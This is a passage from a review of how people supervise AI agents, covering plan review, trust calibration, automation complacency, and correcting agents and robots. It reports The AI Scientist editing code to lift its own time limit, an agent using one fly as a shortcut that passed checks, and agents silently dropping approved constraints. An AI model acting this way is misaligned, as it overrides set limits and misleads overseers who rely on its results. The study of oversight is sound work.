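| Average | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Editing clearly helped only with the currency task. The user wanted to buy euros and sell dollars, and the plan put both transactions under one main step. The assistant turned each main step into a single action, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. Splitting the step in two repaired the plan. The task failed every time without editing and succeeded in 10 to 13 per cent of cases with it, so most people who could have split the step didn't, although the tutorial had explained the rule.

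A reader can find the fault in the currency plan only by knowing how the software turns steps into actions, because the plan's English is correct. He et al. suggest showing the agent's predicted action beside each step while the user is still editing. For this plan, the display would have shown one purchase and no sale.

Editing made all three sound plans worse on average. The damage is clearest in the alarm task, where the user wanted an alarm at 7:30 every weekday, with Thursday's moved to 8:00 in the evening. When the plan ran automatically, it succeeded 95 per cent of the time if unedited, but only 75 per cent of the time if users had been free to edit it. The second figure rose to 94 per cent when the researchers excluded plans that editing had made worse, so bad edits account for nearly all of the loss. Editing also lowered the average quality of the repair plan, which had an unnecessary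 last step that users should have deleted.

Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. They used the delete button 394 times, more than the buttons for adding and splitting steps combined. Some may have thought the researchers wanted them to edit, and a supervisor with a real alarm to set might leave a good plan alone.

### Why wrong plans get through

The researchers also asked participants whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. They counted trust as calibrated if someone trusted a plan graded 5 or distrusted a plan with a lower grade. Participants met this standard about half the time in all four groups, so neither editing the plan nor supervising the run calibrated their trust.

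By calculation from the published figures, the 127 people who could not edit the plans distrusted about 13 per cent of the faulty plans and about 13 per cent of the sound ones. Their distrust was therefore practically no guide to whether a plan was faulty, and they scored well on the sound plans only because they trusted most plans. Across all participants, the correlation between a plan's grade and people's trust in it was 0.056, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

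He and colleagues think the faulty plans convinced people because they were neatly organised and covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement." This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, since nobody saw the same fault in an untidy plan. In the pilot study, the three tasks with faulty plans were rated riskier than the others, which might be expected to make people more suspicious.

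The measure of calibrated trust also has a problem, because the question was about the outcome but the researchers marked the answers against the plan's grade. The credit card plan scored 3 because it left out a step for finding the full card number, so trusting it counted as a mistake, yet 78 per cent of its automatic runs ended correctly. Trusting the Japan trip plan counted as correct, although its automatic runs nearly always failed. These cases make the figure of one half hard to interpret. Trust in the currency plan was still misplaced, since 80 to 89 per cent of the people who couldn't edit it trusted it, and it never worked unedited.

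The design guide *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) concludes from the experiment that many critical systems should plan automatically and involve the user only during execution. For the highest risks, it recommends that an expert also approve the plan first. The first recommendation goes further than the results support. Involving users only during execution succeeded 53 per cent of the time, about the same as not involving them at all, and failed every currency task because users could not add a missing transaction once the run had started. Expert reviewers may well do better than these participants, but the experiment didn't include any.

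### Explanations and questions

An explanation might help when a plan's neatness misleads people. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared plans from GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, with plans from Fast Downward, a classical planner that searches through possible sequences of actions under fixed rules. In this study, Fast Downward either returned a correct plan or reported that none existed. The 30 participants reviewed plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms with two grippers. Each judged two plans from Fast Downward and two from each of three versions of the GPT-4o planner: a basic version, one that explained its plans, and one that let the user choose a step from which the model would rewrite the plan. All of Fast Downward's plans were correct, but only half of GPT-4o's were.

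People judged 76 per cent of the basic GPT-4o plans correctly and 88 per cent of those that came with an explanation, but the explanations made no significant difference to their trust in the planner. On a seven-point scale, they rated their trust in Fast Downward at 5.7 before learning whether its plan was right and 6.3 afterwards. Their trust in the basic GPT-4o planner stayed close to 4.

The improvement in accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks. The explanations included the verdict, for example that a plan was wrong because the robot had failed to move a particular ball. People read the verdict before judging the explained plans but learned it only after judging the basic ones. Knowing it very likely helped, though 12 per cent of the judgements were still wrong. The researchers also wrote the explanations by hand. An agent that had misunderstood a task would probably write a confident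 explanation of its mistaken plan, and the study doesn't show how people would respond to one.

The rewriting version gives some reason for caution. People judged 69 per cent of its plans correctly, a smaller share than with the basic planner, but trusted it slightly more. With so few participants, both differences could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues suggest that participants may have assumed a revised plan was a corrected one, even though the same model wrote both the original and the revision.

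Asking reviewers a question may work better than giving them an explanation. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted fault: an incorrect step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to choose a step and say what the AI had assumed in writing it. A second group had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

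The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to mental effort. Asking both questions was no improvement. Participants thought the "what if" question was more helpful, so a company that chose between the two based on user feedback would probably choose the wrong one. In the charity example, someone who asks what step 3 assumes soon sees that it assumes everyone who objects to email has unsubscribed from the newsletter. But Ghosh's participants could already see the finished draft, which may have made the faults easier to notice than they would be in a plan that hasn't run.

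No one appears to have repeated *Plan-Then-Execute* or the planner comparison with a 2026 model. Newer models presumably write fewer faulty plans, so reviewers would see fewer plans they could repair and more good plans they could make worse. The newer models also write at least as fluently, so their remaining faults are probably no easier to see.

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the closest recent study of people repairing plans, observed only 13 people at an industrial research laboratory as they repaired plans for a group of cooperating agents. Ten inspected and cleaned up a plan before running it, while three ran it early and used the failures to guide their edits. All 13 used language models daily or constantly and described themselves as fairly careful checkers, but they tired over sessions of one to three hours, and late in a session they accepted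 plausible results that they would have checked at the start.

### From a sound plan to a wrong result

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, the plan for the Japan trip was sound, but only 6 per cent of runs succeeded when nobody intervened. The plan told the agent to show the user the possible itineraries and ask for a choice. In the automatic runs, the agent made the choice itself, usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request, and then based the hotel booking on it. Even when users could check each action, fewer than a quarter of the runs ended correctly, so most people let the wrong itinerary through.

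Across the experiment, 717 tasks had a plan graded 5, and 235 of them, about a third, still failed. In nearly half of these failures, the agent chose the right kind of action but got a detail wrong, such as the itinerary. In nearly all the others, it produced no valid action. Today's agents fail much less often on tasks this simple, but both kinds of error remain possible whenever software has to turn a sentence into a command.

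*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) calls the difference between what a user asks for and what an agent does the goal-plan-execution gap. An agent can misread the goal when it writes the plan, and it can depart from the plan when it acts. Reviewing the plan can catch only the first error. One of the paper's examples is The AI Scientist, a system that Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. When its experiments exceeded the time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Someone reviewing a plan to "run the experiment" would have seen no sign of this.

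Passi and Singh also spent time with a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies in videos moved when a small light was on and when it was off. The researchers expected the agent to calculate an average for each fly and then average those across the group.

The agent used one fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group's true average, so the output fell within the accepted range and the researchers at first counted the run as a success. They found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had produced the numbers. If the agent had written the expected method as its plan, a reviewer would have been right to approve it, but would not have learned that the agent would use only one fly.

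A researcher at the laboratory described a subtler danger in a task that labels the movements of a fly's legs. Python and MATLAB, two programming languages common in science, number the first item in a list differently: Python starts at 0 and MATLAB at 1. An agent that passes data between them without adjusting for this shifts every label by one video frame. The program runs without an error and the graph looks reasonable. Reviewing the plan would not reveal the mistake, because the step would read something like "match the labels to the walking periods", which is correct.

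A more detailed plan can close part of the gap, for example by stating that the agent must calculate each fly's average separately or that frame numbers start at 0. The laboratory's scientists argued about how much of the method to put in the agent's instructions, and worried that too much detail would give the agent the solution and spoil the test. A supervisor who only wants the work done doesn't have that worry, but still has to write and read all the detail. Passi and Singh conclude that sparse instructions leave the agent too much discretion, while exhaustive ones defeat the purpose of delegating. Their evidence comes from a few closely observed cases, so it shows how a good plan can fail but not how often.

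The sensible compromise is to spell out the steps where a shortcut would do harm but the result would still look right. For the charity, that means saying how the agent should recognise when two records belong to the same donor, since a receipt for half of someone's donations looks normal. The layout of the receipts doesn't need to be spelled out, because anyone who opens one will see if it is wrong.

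A trial run shows some of what the text of a plan can't. He and colleagues suggest letting the agent carry out its plan in a simulation first, so the user can see the results before deciding whether to change anything. The charity's agent can do almost the same without a simulator by creating all the receipts without sending them. The manager can then open a few and look for a donor known to have phoned. This takes longer than reading five lines, so it is mainly worth doing before a step that nobody can undo.

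### When the plan changes during the run

Agents often revise their plans when they meet an error or find that something is missing. Suppose the charity's agent can't open the notes on the donors' records because its account lacks permission. It might stop and ask, or it might rewrite step 3 to use only the newsletter list and carry on. The rewritten step would depart from the plan the manager approved and bring back the fault the manager had removed.

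Some agents display a live version of the plan that updates as they work. This is better than leaving the old version on the screen, but the manager has to remember the earlier wording to notice that half of step 3 has disappeared. Passi and Singh complain that many such displays are designed around what the system can easily show rather than what the user needs to notice. Here the manager needs to see the deleted words next to the new ones, with the reason for the change.

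Revisions can also alter steps that nobody meant to change. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* includes a test of how well a language model uses written feedback to repair 1,150 deliberately broken plans. When the model rewrote the whole plan, it left between 97.3 and 100 per cent of the other steps unchanged, depending on the type of repair. In a plan with 20 other steps, the lower figure means roughly one unrequested change in every two revisions.

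The researchers also tried letting the model rewrite only the part that needed repair. This left the other steps unchanged, and the rewritten part nearly always fitted back into the plan, but the repaired plans tended to be further in structure from the correct plan. On arithmetic problems, they led to the right answer 54.5 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent when the model rewrote the whole plan. Showing the model the full plan while it repaired one part raised the figure only to about 66 per cent. Freezing the approved steps is therefore a poor way to protect them. It seems better to let the agent revise the whole plan and show the supervisor every change.

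The prototype in that study posts a short summary after each revision, with the number of steps created and the names of those added or removed. The study didn't test whether the summaries helped people catch faults, and a count of steps would not show that an existing step had lost a condition. Ordinary software can compare the versions of the plan before and after a revision word for word. This comparison is more trustworthy than the agent's own description of its changes, which may omit a change the agent doesn't treat as important.

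If an agent asked for approval after every revision, people would soon click through carelessly, as they do with any other stream of prompts. The agent can reorder two harmless steps without asking and note the change in the trace. It should stop if a revision removes a constraint, changes who or what the work affects, or adds a step that nobody can undo. The charity's agent would then stop and ask only about the notes it can't open, and the manager could give it permission or check those records by hand.

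## Watching the system while it runs

After the charity's manager approves the plan for the tax receipts, the agent starts working with the donor database and its trace scrolls up the screen. One line reads "Exported 1,000 donations". The line is true, but the database never returns more than 1,000 records per request, and the charity received about 1,400 donations last year. Some donors will get a receipt for too little and others will get none.

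To catch this, the manager has to be reading while nothing seems wrong, remember roughly how many donations came in, and notice that the round number is odd before the agent moves on. The manager has nothing to do for most of the run. Psychologists have studied this kind of work for decades, mostly with people watching dials and pictures, and have found that people often miss faults they could easily have seen.

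### Four gauges and two other jobs

The best-known experiment on complacency used a simple flight simulator. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, gave 24 adults three jobs on one screen. They used a joystick to keep a moving symbol in the centre of a window, switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level, and monitored four temperature and pressure gauges. Software did most of the monitoring for them.

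Sixteen times in every ten-minute block, the pointer of one gauge drifted from its normal position. If the software detected the drift, a red light came on and the software corrected the fault within four seconds. If it didn't, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had ten seconds to spot the drift and press a key. The participants knew that the software was imperfect and that they had to catch whatever it missed. The researchers also told them to concentrate on the other two jobs.

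In the constant-reliability condition, the software caught 14 of 16 faults in every block for some participants and 9 of 16 for others. In the variable-reliability condition, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. The researchers expected participants in the constant-reliability condition to make up their minds about the software early and stop questioning it.

In the first block, the two groups did not differ significantly. After the fourth block, the variable group was catching more than 80 per cent of the faults that the software missed, while the constant group averaged about a third. The researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes of the two hours, and the constant group improved but did not catch up with the variable group.

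Both groups could see the faults, since they had detected most of them during practice, when they watched the gauges without help. The variable group also did as well as the other group on the joystick and fuel tasks, so it hadn't gained its advantage by neglecting them.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) covers two experiments with 40 people in all and reports that the difference began at about 20 minutes. When people had only the gauges to watch, they detected the software's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. But people usually start a language agent so they can do something else, and a manager who answers email during the run is in the harder condition of monitoring while doing other work. Stopping the email to read the trace properly for five minutes might well catch more than glancing at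 it for an hour, although nobody has tested this with a trace.

The researchers were surprised that, within the constant group, people whose software missed seven faults per block did not detect a significantly different share of them than people whose software missed two. Constant reliability seemed to dull attention more than high reliability did. But the experiment had only 24 people in four subgroups, so it could easily have overlooked a moderate difference.

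Agents' performance varies a great deal from task to task, which ought to keep a supervisor alert, but the supervisor may not notice the variation. An agent that is good at adding up donations and poor at exporting them describes both steps in the same confident prose. The participants in the simulator, by contrast, could tell from the lights and pointers how well the software was doing.

### Losing track of where things stand

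A person can miss a fault because they weren't looking or because they didn't understand what they saw. *Situation awareness* is the usual name for perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means and anticipating what will follow. People are *out of the loop* if they lose this awareness while a machine does the work and then struggle when they have to take over.

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, asked people to make navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to give advice. Their control ranged from deciding alone, to approving the system's choice, to leaving the decision to the system. Then the system failed and everyone had to decide unaided. People who had worked with automation took longer to decide, and slower decisions were associated with poorer situation awareness.

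The loss was mainly in understanding. People under full automation had taken in much of the basic information but understood less well what it meant. Endsley and Kiris attributed this to the shift from working on the problem to receiving the results. Leaving people some control over the decision reduced the loss. The charity's manager might likewise be able to recite the line about 1,000 donations without having asked whether 1,000 was the right number.

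Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, looked for the same pattern across 18 experiments. They divided tasks into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They ranked a system as more automated if the machine took over later stages or did more of the work within a stage. More automation improved routine performance and tended to lower workload, but it also reduced situation awareness, and people performed worse when the automation failed. These harms seemed most likely once the machine went beyond analysing information to choosing the action.

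The analysis summarised results by statistical significance, so it shows the direction of these effects more reliably than their size. Still, a language agent usually crosses that boundary within seconds of starting. A designer can return individual decisions to the person supervising. The charity's agent could list the number of donations it found for each month and let the manager decide whether the export was complete. The list would probably reveal that November and December were missing.

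Short spells of automation may do little damage to manual performance. In a separate experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues had people do all three simulator jobs by hand for ten minutes, hand one of them to the software for ten, and then take it back. Over four such cycles, the researchers found no lasting loss of performance after the return to manual control. But people reported noticing only 50 per cent of the software's planted deviations on the joystick task, 40 per cent on the gauges and 25 per cent on fuel management, the most complicated of the three. Each task had only six people, and because they reported from memory after the block, they may have noticed more than they remembered.

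Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents create the same out-of-the-loop problem. They cite interviews and observations of experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. Someone who does this has a mental picture of what the agent planned rather than what it is doing. Keeping that picture up to date takes work, because the commands, intermediate results and revised plans are scattered across parts of the display that may change or disappear.

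### Where attention goes

In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey trace both complacency and automation bias to attention. People give less attention to a system that seems to work, and nothing prompts them to give it more until something visibly goes wrong. They may then fail to act when the system misses a problem (an error of omission) or follow its bad advice (an error of commission).

If this is right, it makes sense that *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found experts susceptible too. Expertise helps people recognise a fault only once they attend to it. A fundraiser with 20 years' experience would know at once that 1,000 donations was too few, but only if they read the line. Practice has the same limitation. The constant-reliability group in the simulator got used to the software over nearly two hours of practice before it shut down.

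The evidence on training is mixed, although the review concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) found that training people about the bias reduced errors of commission in a simulated flight task, but not errors of omission. People who had learned to distrust an instruction could check it when it appeared, but it is harder to train someone to notice when one is missing. Warning supervisors about false statements in a trace may therefore help, but they would still miss a step that the agent left out.

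Skitka and colleagues mainly tested whether two-person crews would do better than people working alone. They found that the crews were just as likely to miss events that the automation failed to report, and just as likely to follow its wrong directives when other instruments contradicted them.

If two people each caught 40 per cent of faults independently, together they would catch 64 per cent, because a fault would get through only if both missed it. A crew that does no better than one person must therefore be missing largely the same faults, or failing to act on some that one member notices. Each may assume the other is checking, or both may look where the automation directs them.

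Having a colleague watch the same trace is therefore a doubtful safeguard. It might help to give the second person a different source, such as the charity's bank statement, and have them total the donations without seeing the agent's figure. This would at least stop both people from starting with the same number, though the crew experiment didn't test it.

### Missing what rarely appears

Faults in a good agent's work are rare, and rarity itself makes things harder to find. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools among pictures of other objects, a laboratory version of screening luggage. They varied the target's *prevalence*, meaning how often a tool was present. The tendency to miss a larger share of rarer targets is called the *prevalence effect*. The last column below applies the miss rates to 1,000 images.

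| Images containing a target | Share of targets missed | Targets missed per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 3 |

People also gave up searching sooner when targets were rare. That is reasonable if most images contain no target, but it makes people more likely to miss the few targets that appear. Unlike the vigilance decrement, the prevalence effect can cause mistakes even when a supervisor has just started watching.

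As agents make fewer errors, then, supervisors should catch a smaller share of those that remain. The number of errors they miss should still fall, but by much less than the agent's error rate. In the table, targets become 50 times rarer between the first row and the last, while the number missed falls by a factor of nearly 12. If supervisors still missed 7 per cent of targets in the last row, they would miss fewer than one per 1,000 images, rather than the three implied by the experiment.

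The gain could also disappear if people give a better agent riskier work, since three missed errors in a project's notes do less damage than one in its payroll. A long trace may also contain only one bad line in several thousand, which is far below the lowest prevalence in the experiment, so the table doesn't include a miss rate for that case.

The simulator result does not fit well with the prevalence effect, since people who had to catch seven failures in ten minutes did no better than those who had to catch two. However, the subgroups were small, and even two failures in ten minutes is a much higher rate than that of an agent that fails once a week. Both results may be right over the ranges the researchers tested.

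### When checking less is reasonable

Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and Complacency*, argue that it is unfair to count a missed fault as poor monitoring, as this section has so far. A person with several things to watch cannot look at all of them all the time, and a sensible person looks least often at whatever seldom needs attention. Even someone who divided their attention perfectly would sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault appeared. To show complacency, researchers would therefore need to work out how often the person should have looked and then show that they looked less often, rather than rely on the miss alone.

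A rough standard for an agent's actions is that checking one is worthwhile if:

time to check < chance of a fault × chance of spotting it × time lost if it goes through

Suppose checking a command takes 20 seconds, one command in 500 is faulty, and the supervisor spots half of the faults they look at. If a missed fault takes an hour to repair, each check saves 3.6 seconds on average, so skipping it is sensible. If the command deletes shared data and a mistake would take a 40-hour working week to repair, each check saves 144 seconds on average, so the supervisor should make it. A supervisor who skips both checks is sampling rationally in the first case but being complacent in the second, even if nothing ever goes wrong.

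A supervisor who samples rationally spends more time on actions that could do more harm, and looks more often when the agent moves to an unfamiliar task or its error rate rises. A complacent supervisor gives every action the same brief look. Software can record how long someone had a command open before approving it, or whether they expanded that part of the trace, even when there is no fault to catch. These records don't prove that anyone read the command, but they are better evidence than a count of missed faults.

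The calculation requires an error rate, however, which a well-meaning supervisor can misjudge. People estimate an agent's reliability largely from the errors they notice. Somebody who checks very little will notice few errors, conclude that there are few, and feel justified in checking even less. This may be rational given what they believe about the error rate, but that belief may be badly wrong. The supervisor can guard against this by thoroughly checking a small random sample of finished steps, including routine ones that look fine.

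The objection has some merit against the gauge experiment. Parasuraman and colleagues measured missed faults rather than how often people looked at the gauges. They had told people to concentrate on the other jobs, and missed faults corrected themselves after ten seconds, so it was arguably reasonable not to look at the gauges much.

Rational sampling can't easily account for the whole pattern, though. A rational sampler should have looked more often at software that missed seven faults per block than at software that missed two, but detection showed no sign of that. The variable group's software missed four and a half faults per block on average, midway between those two levels, yet the group caught far more than either constant subgroup. A defender of rational sampling could fairly reply that when reliability keeps changing, people also learn from each look how well the software is working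 at the moment, which makes looking more valuable. The experiment is good evidence that steady automation reduces checking, but weaker evidence that people checked less than they should have.

### From dials and images to text

None of these experiments had people watch a language agent. The complacency result comes from a task with four gauges, the crew result from a simulated flight, and the prevalence effect from pictures of objects. Endsley and Kiris's navigation decisions are somewhat closer to office work, but their participants didn't have to follow hundreds of lines written by the system doing the job. In *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) reviewed 52 articles from the journal *Human Factors* and observed that automation research has concentrated on perception and movement tasks, often in emergencies. They left open how far the findings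 apply to office work.

Some differences favour the reader of a trace. The faulty pointer returned to normal after ten seconds and left no record, whereas text usually stays on the screen or in a log. A supervisor who looks away can scroll back, or search for a word such as "delete".

Other differences make text harder to monitor. The participants in the simulator knew exactly what a fault looked like, and anyone who glanced at a gauge would notice a pointer out of place. "Exported 1,000 donations" looks like every other line, and the manager has to know something about the charity to see that it is wrong, so attention is necessary but may not be enough. Reading also takes longer. Someone can check four gauges in a second or two, but may need minutes to read 40 lines of commands, while the agent adds more. A trace also often includes the agent's explanation of why everything is in order,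 whereas the gauges came without commentary.

The closest test with text is Anthropic's planted-command study, in which testers caught a smaller share of the commands later in a session. But those testers were answering approval prompts. People watching a run that doesn't stop have less reason to look at any particular line, so they may well do worse. The effects on attention probably carry over to text, since they don't depend on the use of dials, but the percentages shouldn't be applied outside the experiments that produced them.

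### What experienced users of coding agents do

Much of the evidence on how people watch language agents at work comes from Anthropic, which sells one. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared Claude Code users by how many sessions they had completed. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which lets the agent take every action without asking, in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Manual approval was still the default at the time, so these users had chosen to change it.

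More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with about 5 per cent for users with around 10 sessions. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks something or gets interrupted.) Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy: beginners approve each action beforehand and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That would be good supervision, because users would attend to the run as a whole instead of to dozens of harmless prompts. It also fits with users having learned to recognise problems.

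The same figures could also mean that people check less. Someone who approves every action can stop a bad one by refusing it, but after switching the prompts off they can only interrupt, so some of the rise may be interruptions that replace refusals. Turns may also contain more actions when the agent doesn't pause for approval. If a beginner's turn had 10 actions and an experienced user's had 20, interruption rates of 5 and 9 per cent would mean that the experienced user stopped the agent slightly less often per action.

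People sometimes interrupt a system without having caught a fault. In Anthropic's sample, which Claude itself classified, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32 per cent of cases. Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much in 17 per cent. Users had enough help already or wanted to take the next step themselves in 14 per cent, and had changed their requirements in 5 per cent. Vu and colleagues also cite a laboratory experiment in which people whose automation far outperformed them felt that they were contributing too little, and intervened more than they needed to.

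Deciding between the two readings requires knowing how many turns deserved an interruption. Suppose an experienced user interrupts 9 turns out of 100. Anthropic's figure would be 9 per cent however many turns contained a fault. The user is an excellent monitor if 10 turns contained a serious fault and the interruptions stopped 8 of them, but is missing nine out of ten faults if 40 turns contained one and the interruptions stopped 4.

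The experienced users may also differ from the beginners in other ways. The auto-approval data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so only very heavy users, averaging about five sessions a day, could have reached 750 sessions by publication. People who disliked the product or had a bad accident with it would mostly have left before then. The experienced users also had newer models in their later sessions, which may have warranted more freedom.

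Longer runs are harder to watch. The typical turn lasted only about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Bainbridge thought no one could keep watching a quiet display for more than half an hour. People were also less involved in complex tasks, which are harder to follow. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Anthropic points out that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

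Independent data suggest that people mostly object after the agent has stopped. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs, about 69 per cent of them from Claude Code. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5 per cent of turns. In another 45.7 per cent, about ten times as many, they corrected or rejected what the agent had done or reported that it had failed. Objecting afterwards may be efficient when turns are short, but it doesn't protect against actions that can't be undone.

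Baumann and colleagues also used the logs to measure how much of the agent's code users kept. Users kept 65.0 per cent in "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent wrote at least 99 per cent of the code that the user finally saved to the project, and 55.9 per cent in sessions where the user and agent shared the work. The researchers note that users may have kept more when vibe coding because the code was better or because they checked it less, an ambiguity also present in Anthropic's data.

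An automatic scanner found about 3.2 times as many new security vulnerabilities per line in the vibe-coded work as in the shared work, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that users kept more of the code because it was better. Vibe coders may have been building quick prototypes in which security hardly mattered, and the scanner can only recognise certain kinds of flaw. Even so, the comparison is some evidence that vibe coders scrutinised the code less, at least among these early adopters.

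## Correcting the system in words

Suppose the charity's manager notices that "Exported 1,000 donations" can't be right and types "That's wrong, be more careful." The agent has to guess which line the manager means. It may recheck its sums or reread the donors' notes, but neither will help, because the exported file is incomplete.

A more useful reply would be: "The export in step 1 stopped at 1,000 donations, but we received about 1,400. Keep requesting records until your total matches the database's count, and do the same for every export in this job. Then redo steps 2 to 4. Don't change the list of people to leave out, and don't send anything until I've looked."

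To write this correction, the manager has to notice the fault, trace it to a step, and decide what must change and what else the change should apply to. That last decision is easy to forget. If the manager mentions only the donations, the agent may cut off its next export in the same way, or email the receipts it has already made from the incomplete file. The manager also has to consider how long each instruction should last. Checking totals makes sense for every future job, but "don't send anything" would be a nuisance if the agent still obeyed it next week.

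The manager may know that the number is wrong without knowing why. In that case, it is safer to give the agent the evidence ("we received about 1,400") and ask it to find the cause, because if the manager guesses wrong, the agent could try to fix something that works.

Before the agent resumes, the manager should check how it has understood the correction. Repeating the correction in the same words is little evidence that the agent understood it, so it's better to ask about a consequence, such as which months were missing or how many receipts will change. Afterwards the manager can open the receipt of someone who gave in December, which should now exist, and check that a donor who asked not to get emails is still absent.

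Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, built a similar structure into an interface called TaskVM. For each fact that a task involves, the user sees the value they want, whether it must stay as it is, and what the application currently shows. For example, someone who postpones a briefing wants a new date in the calendar and in the message to the team, but wants an already booked flight left unchanged. The task counts as finished only if a separate checker confirms from fresh screenshots that both conditions are met.

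Thirty-seven people felt more able to recover from errors with TaskVM than with a chat interface, and they trusted TaskVM more. The researchers replayed the same runs in both interfaces, so the result doesn't show that people corrected more faults with TaskVM.

### How a robot turns speech into movement

A robot adds a difficulty, because "a bit to the left" has to become a set of joint positions. Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Yell At Your Robot*, solved this with two learned programs, or policies. The upper policy looks at the last few seconds of camera images and picks a short instruction, such as "pick up the sponge". The lower policy takes that instruction, together with the current images and joint positions, and moves the robot's two arms. A person who speaks replaces the upper policy for a moment:

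- action = L(current view, person's words), if the person has intervened
- action = L(current view, H(recent views)), otherwise

The system's upper policy normally chooses a new instruction for its lower policy every four seconds. To intervene, the person says "stop" and then gives a correction, which software transcribes and passes straight to the lower policy.

L can follow instructions only because the researchers trained it on the vocabulary. Operators named a skill aloud, then performed it by moving the arms remotely, and L learned to imitate the movement when given the words. The operators also watched early versions of the robot fail, noted the instructions they wanted to give it, and recorded those movements too. The bag-packing task alone used 1,200 different instructions.

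The researchers also use the corrections to train H. The system saves each correction with the images from around that moment, including the two seconds before the person spoke. H then learns to issue the same instruction in similar situations, while L stays unchanged. After this training, H began issuing instructions to open the gripper wider before the robot tried a grasp again.

The table shows how often the robot completed successive stages of three tasks on its own, and the range of its gains across those stages in percentage points. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so one trial accounts for five points.

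| Task and stages | Success without corrections | Gain with live corrections | Gain after training on corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing one, two, then three items in a bag | 65%, 20%, 0% | 25–50 points | 20–45 points |
| Adding one, two, then three ingredients to a trail mix | 55%, 35%, 20% | 30–45 points | 15–20 points |
| Picking up a plate and sponge, then cleaning the plate | 85%, 60% | 15–25 points | 15–25 points |

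The robot never packed all three items by itself. When a person corrected it, the robot succeeded in between a quarter and a half of its trials, a large improvement but still a poor success rate. The people giving corrections had no background in robotics or computer science. Shi and colleagues attribute the remaining failures mostly to the lower policy, because even a good instruction doesn't help if the robot can't carry it out.

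A year later, Shi, Ichter and colleagues (2025), in *Hi Robot*, put a larger model that understands both images and language in the upper position. It chooses a new instruction every second, or immediately when the user speaks, and can answer aloud. Because it sees the table while it listens, it can work out that "that's not trash" refers to a bowl and tell the robot to put it back. An evaluator who didn't know which system was running judged that its instructions matched what the user wanted over 40 per cent more often than GPT-4o's did in the same position. The researchers didn't report how often tasks succeeded with and without corrections.

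*Hi Robot* also lets the user decide how long a correction lasts. After saying "leave it alone", the user can signal when the robot may return to its earlier task. This is reasonable for someone standing beside the robot, but a user who forgets to signal may not realize why it has stopped tidying. For lasting corrections, *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot safety, describes methods that turn spoken feedback into a safety limit, which the robot's controller enforces regardless of later instructions.

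### Correcting or just trying again

A robot that fails, hears a correction and then succeeds may have succeeded because of the correction, or just because it tried again. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) distinguished between these explanations. They tested five vision-language-action models, which turn images and words directly into movements, in a simulator. Whenever a run failed, they restarted it from the same position in three ways: with no new words but a different random seed (the number that sets the chance variation in the robot's movements), with a correction describing what had gone wrong, and with an inverted correction that gave the opposite advice.

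For three general models, a plain retry succeeded after 28.2 per cent of 390 failed runs, the correction after 12.8 per cent and the opposite advice after 11.8 per cent. For two models designed to follow instructions better, the figures were 11.2, 6.8 and 3.4 per cent. The plain retries had an advantage, because runs with either kind of advice kept the random seed that had already led to failure. That can't explain why the correction did only about as well as the opposite advice in the general models. The content of the correction seems to have had little effect on those robots.

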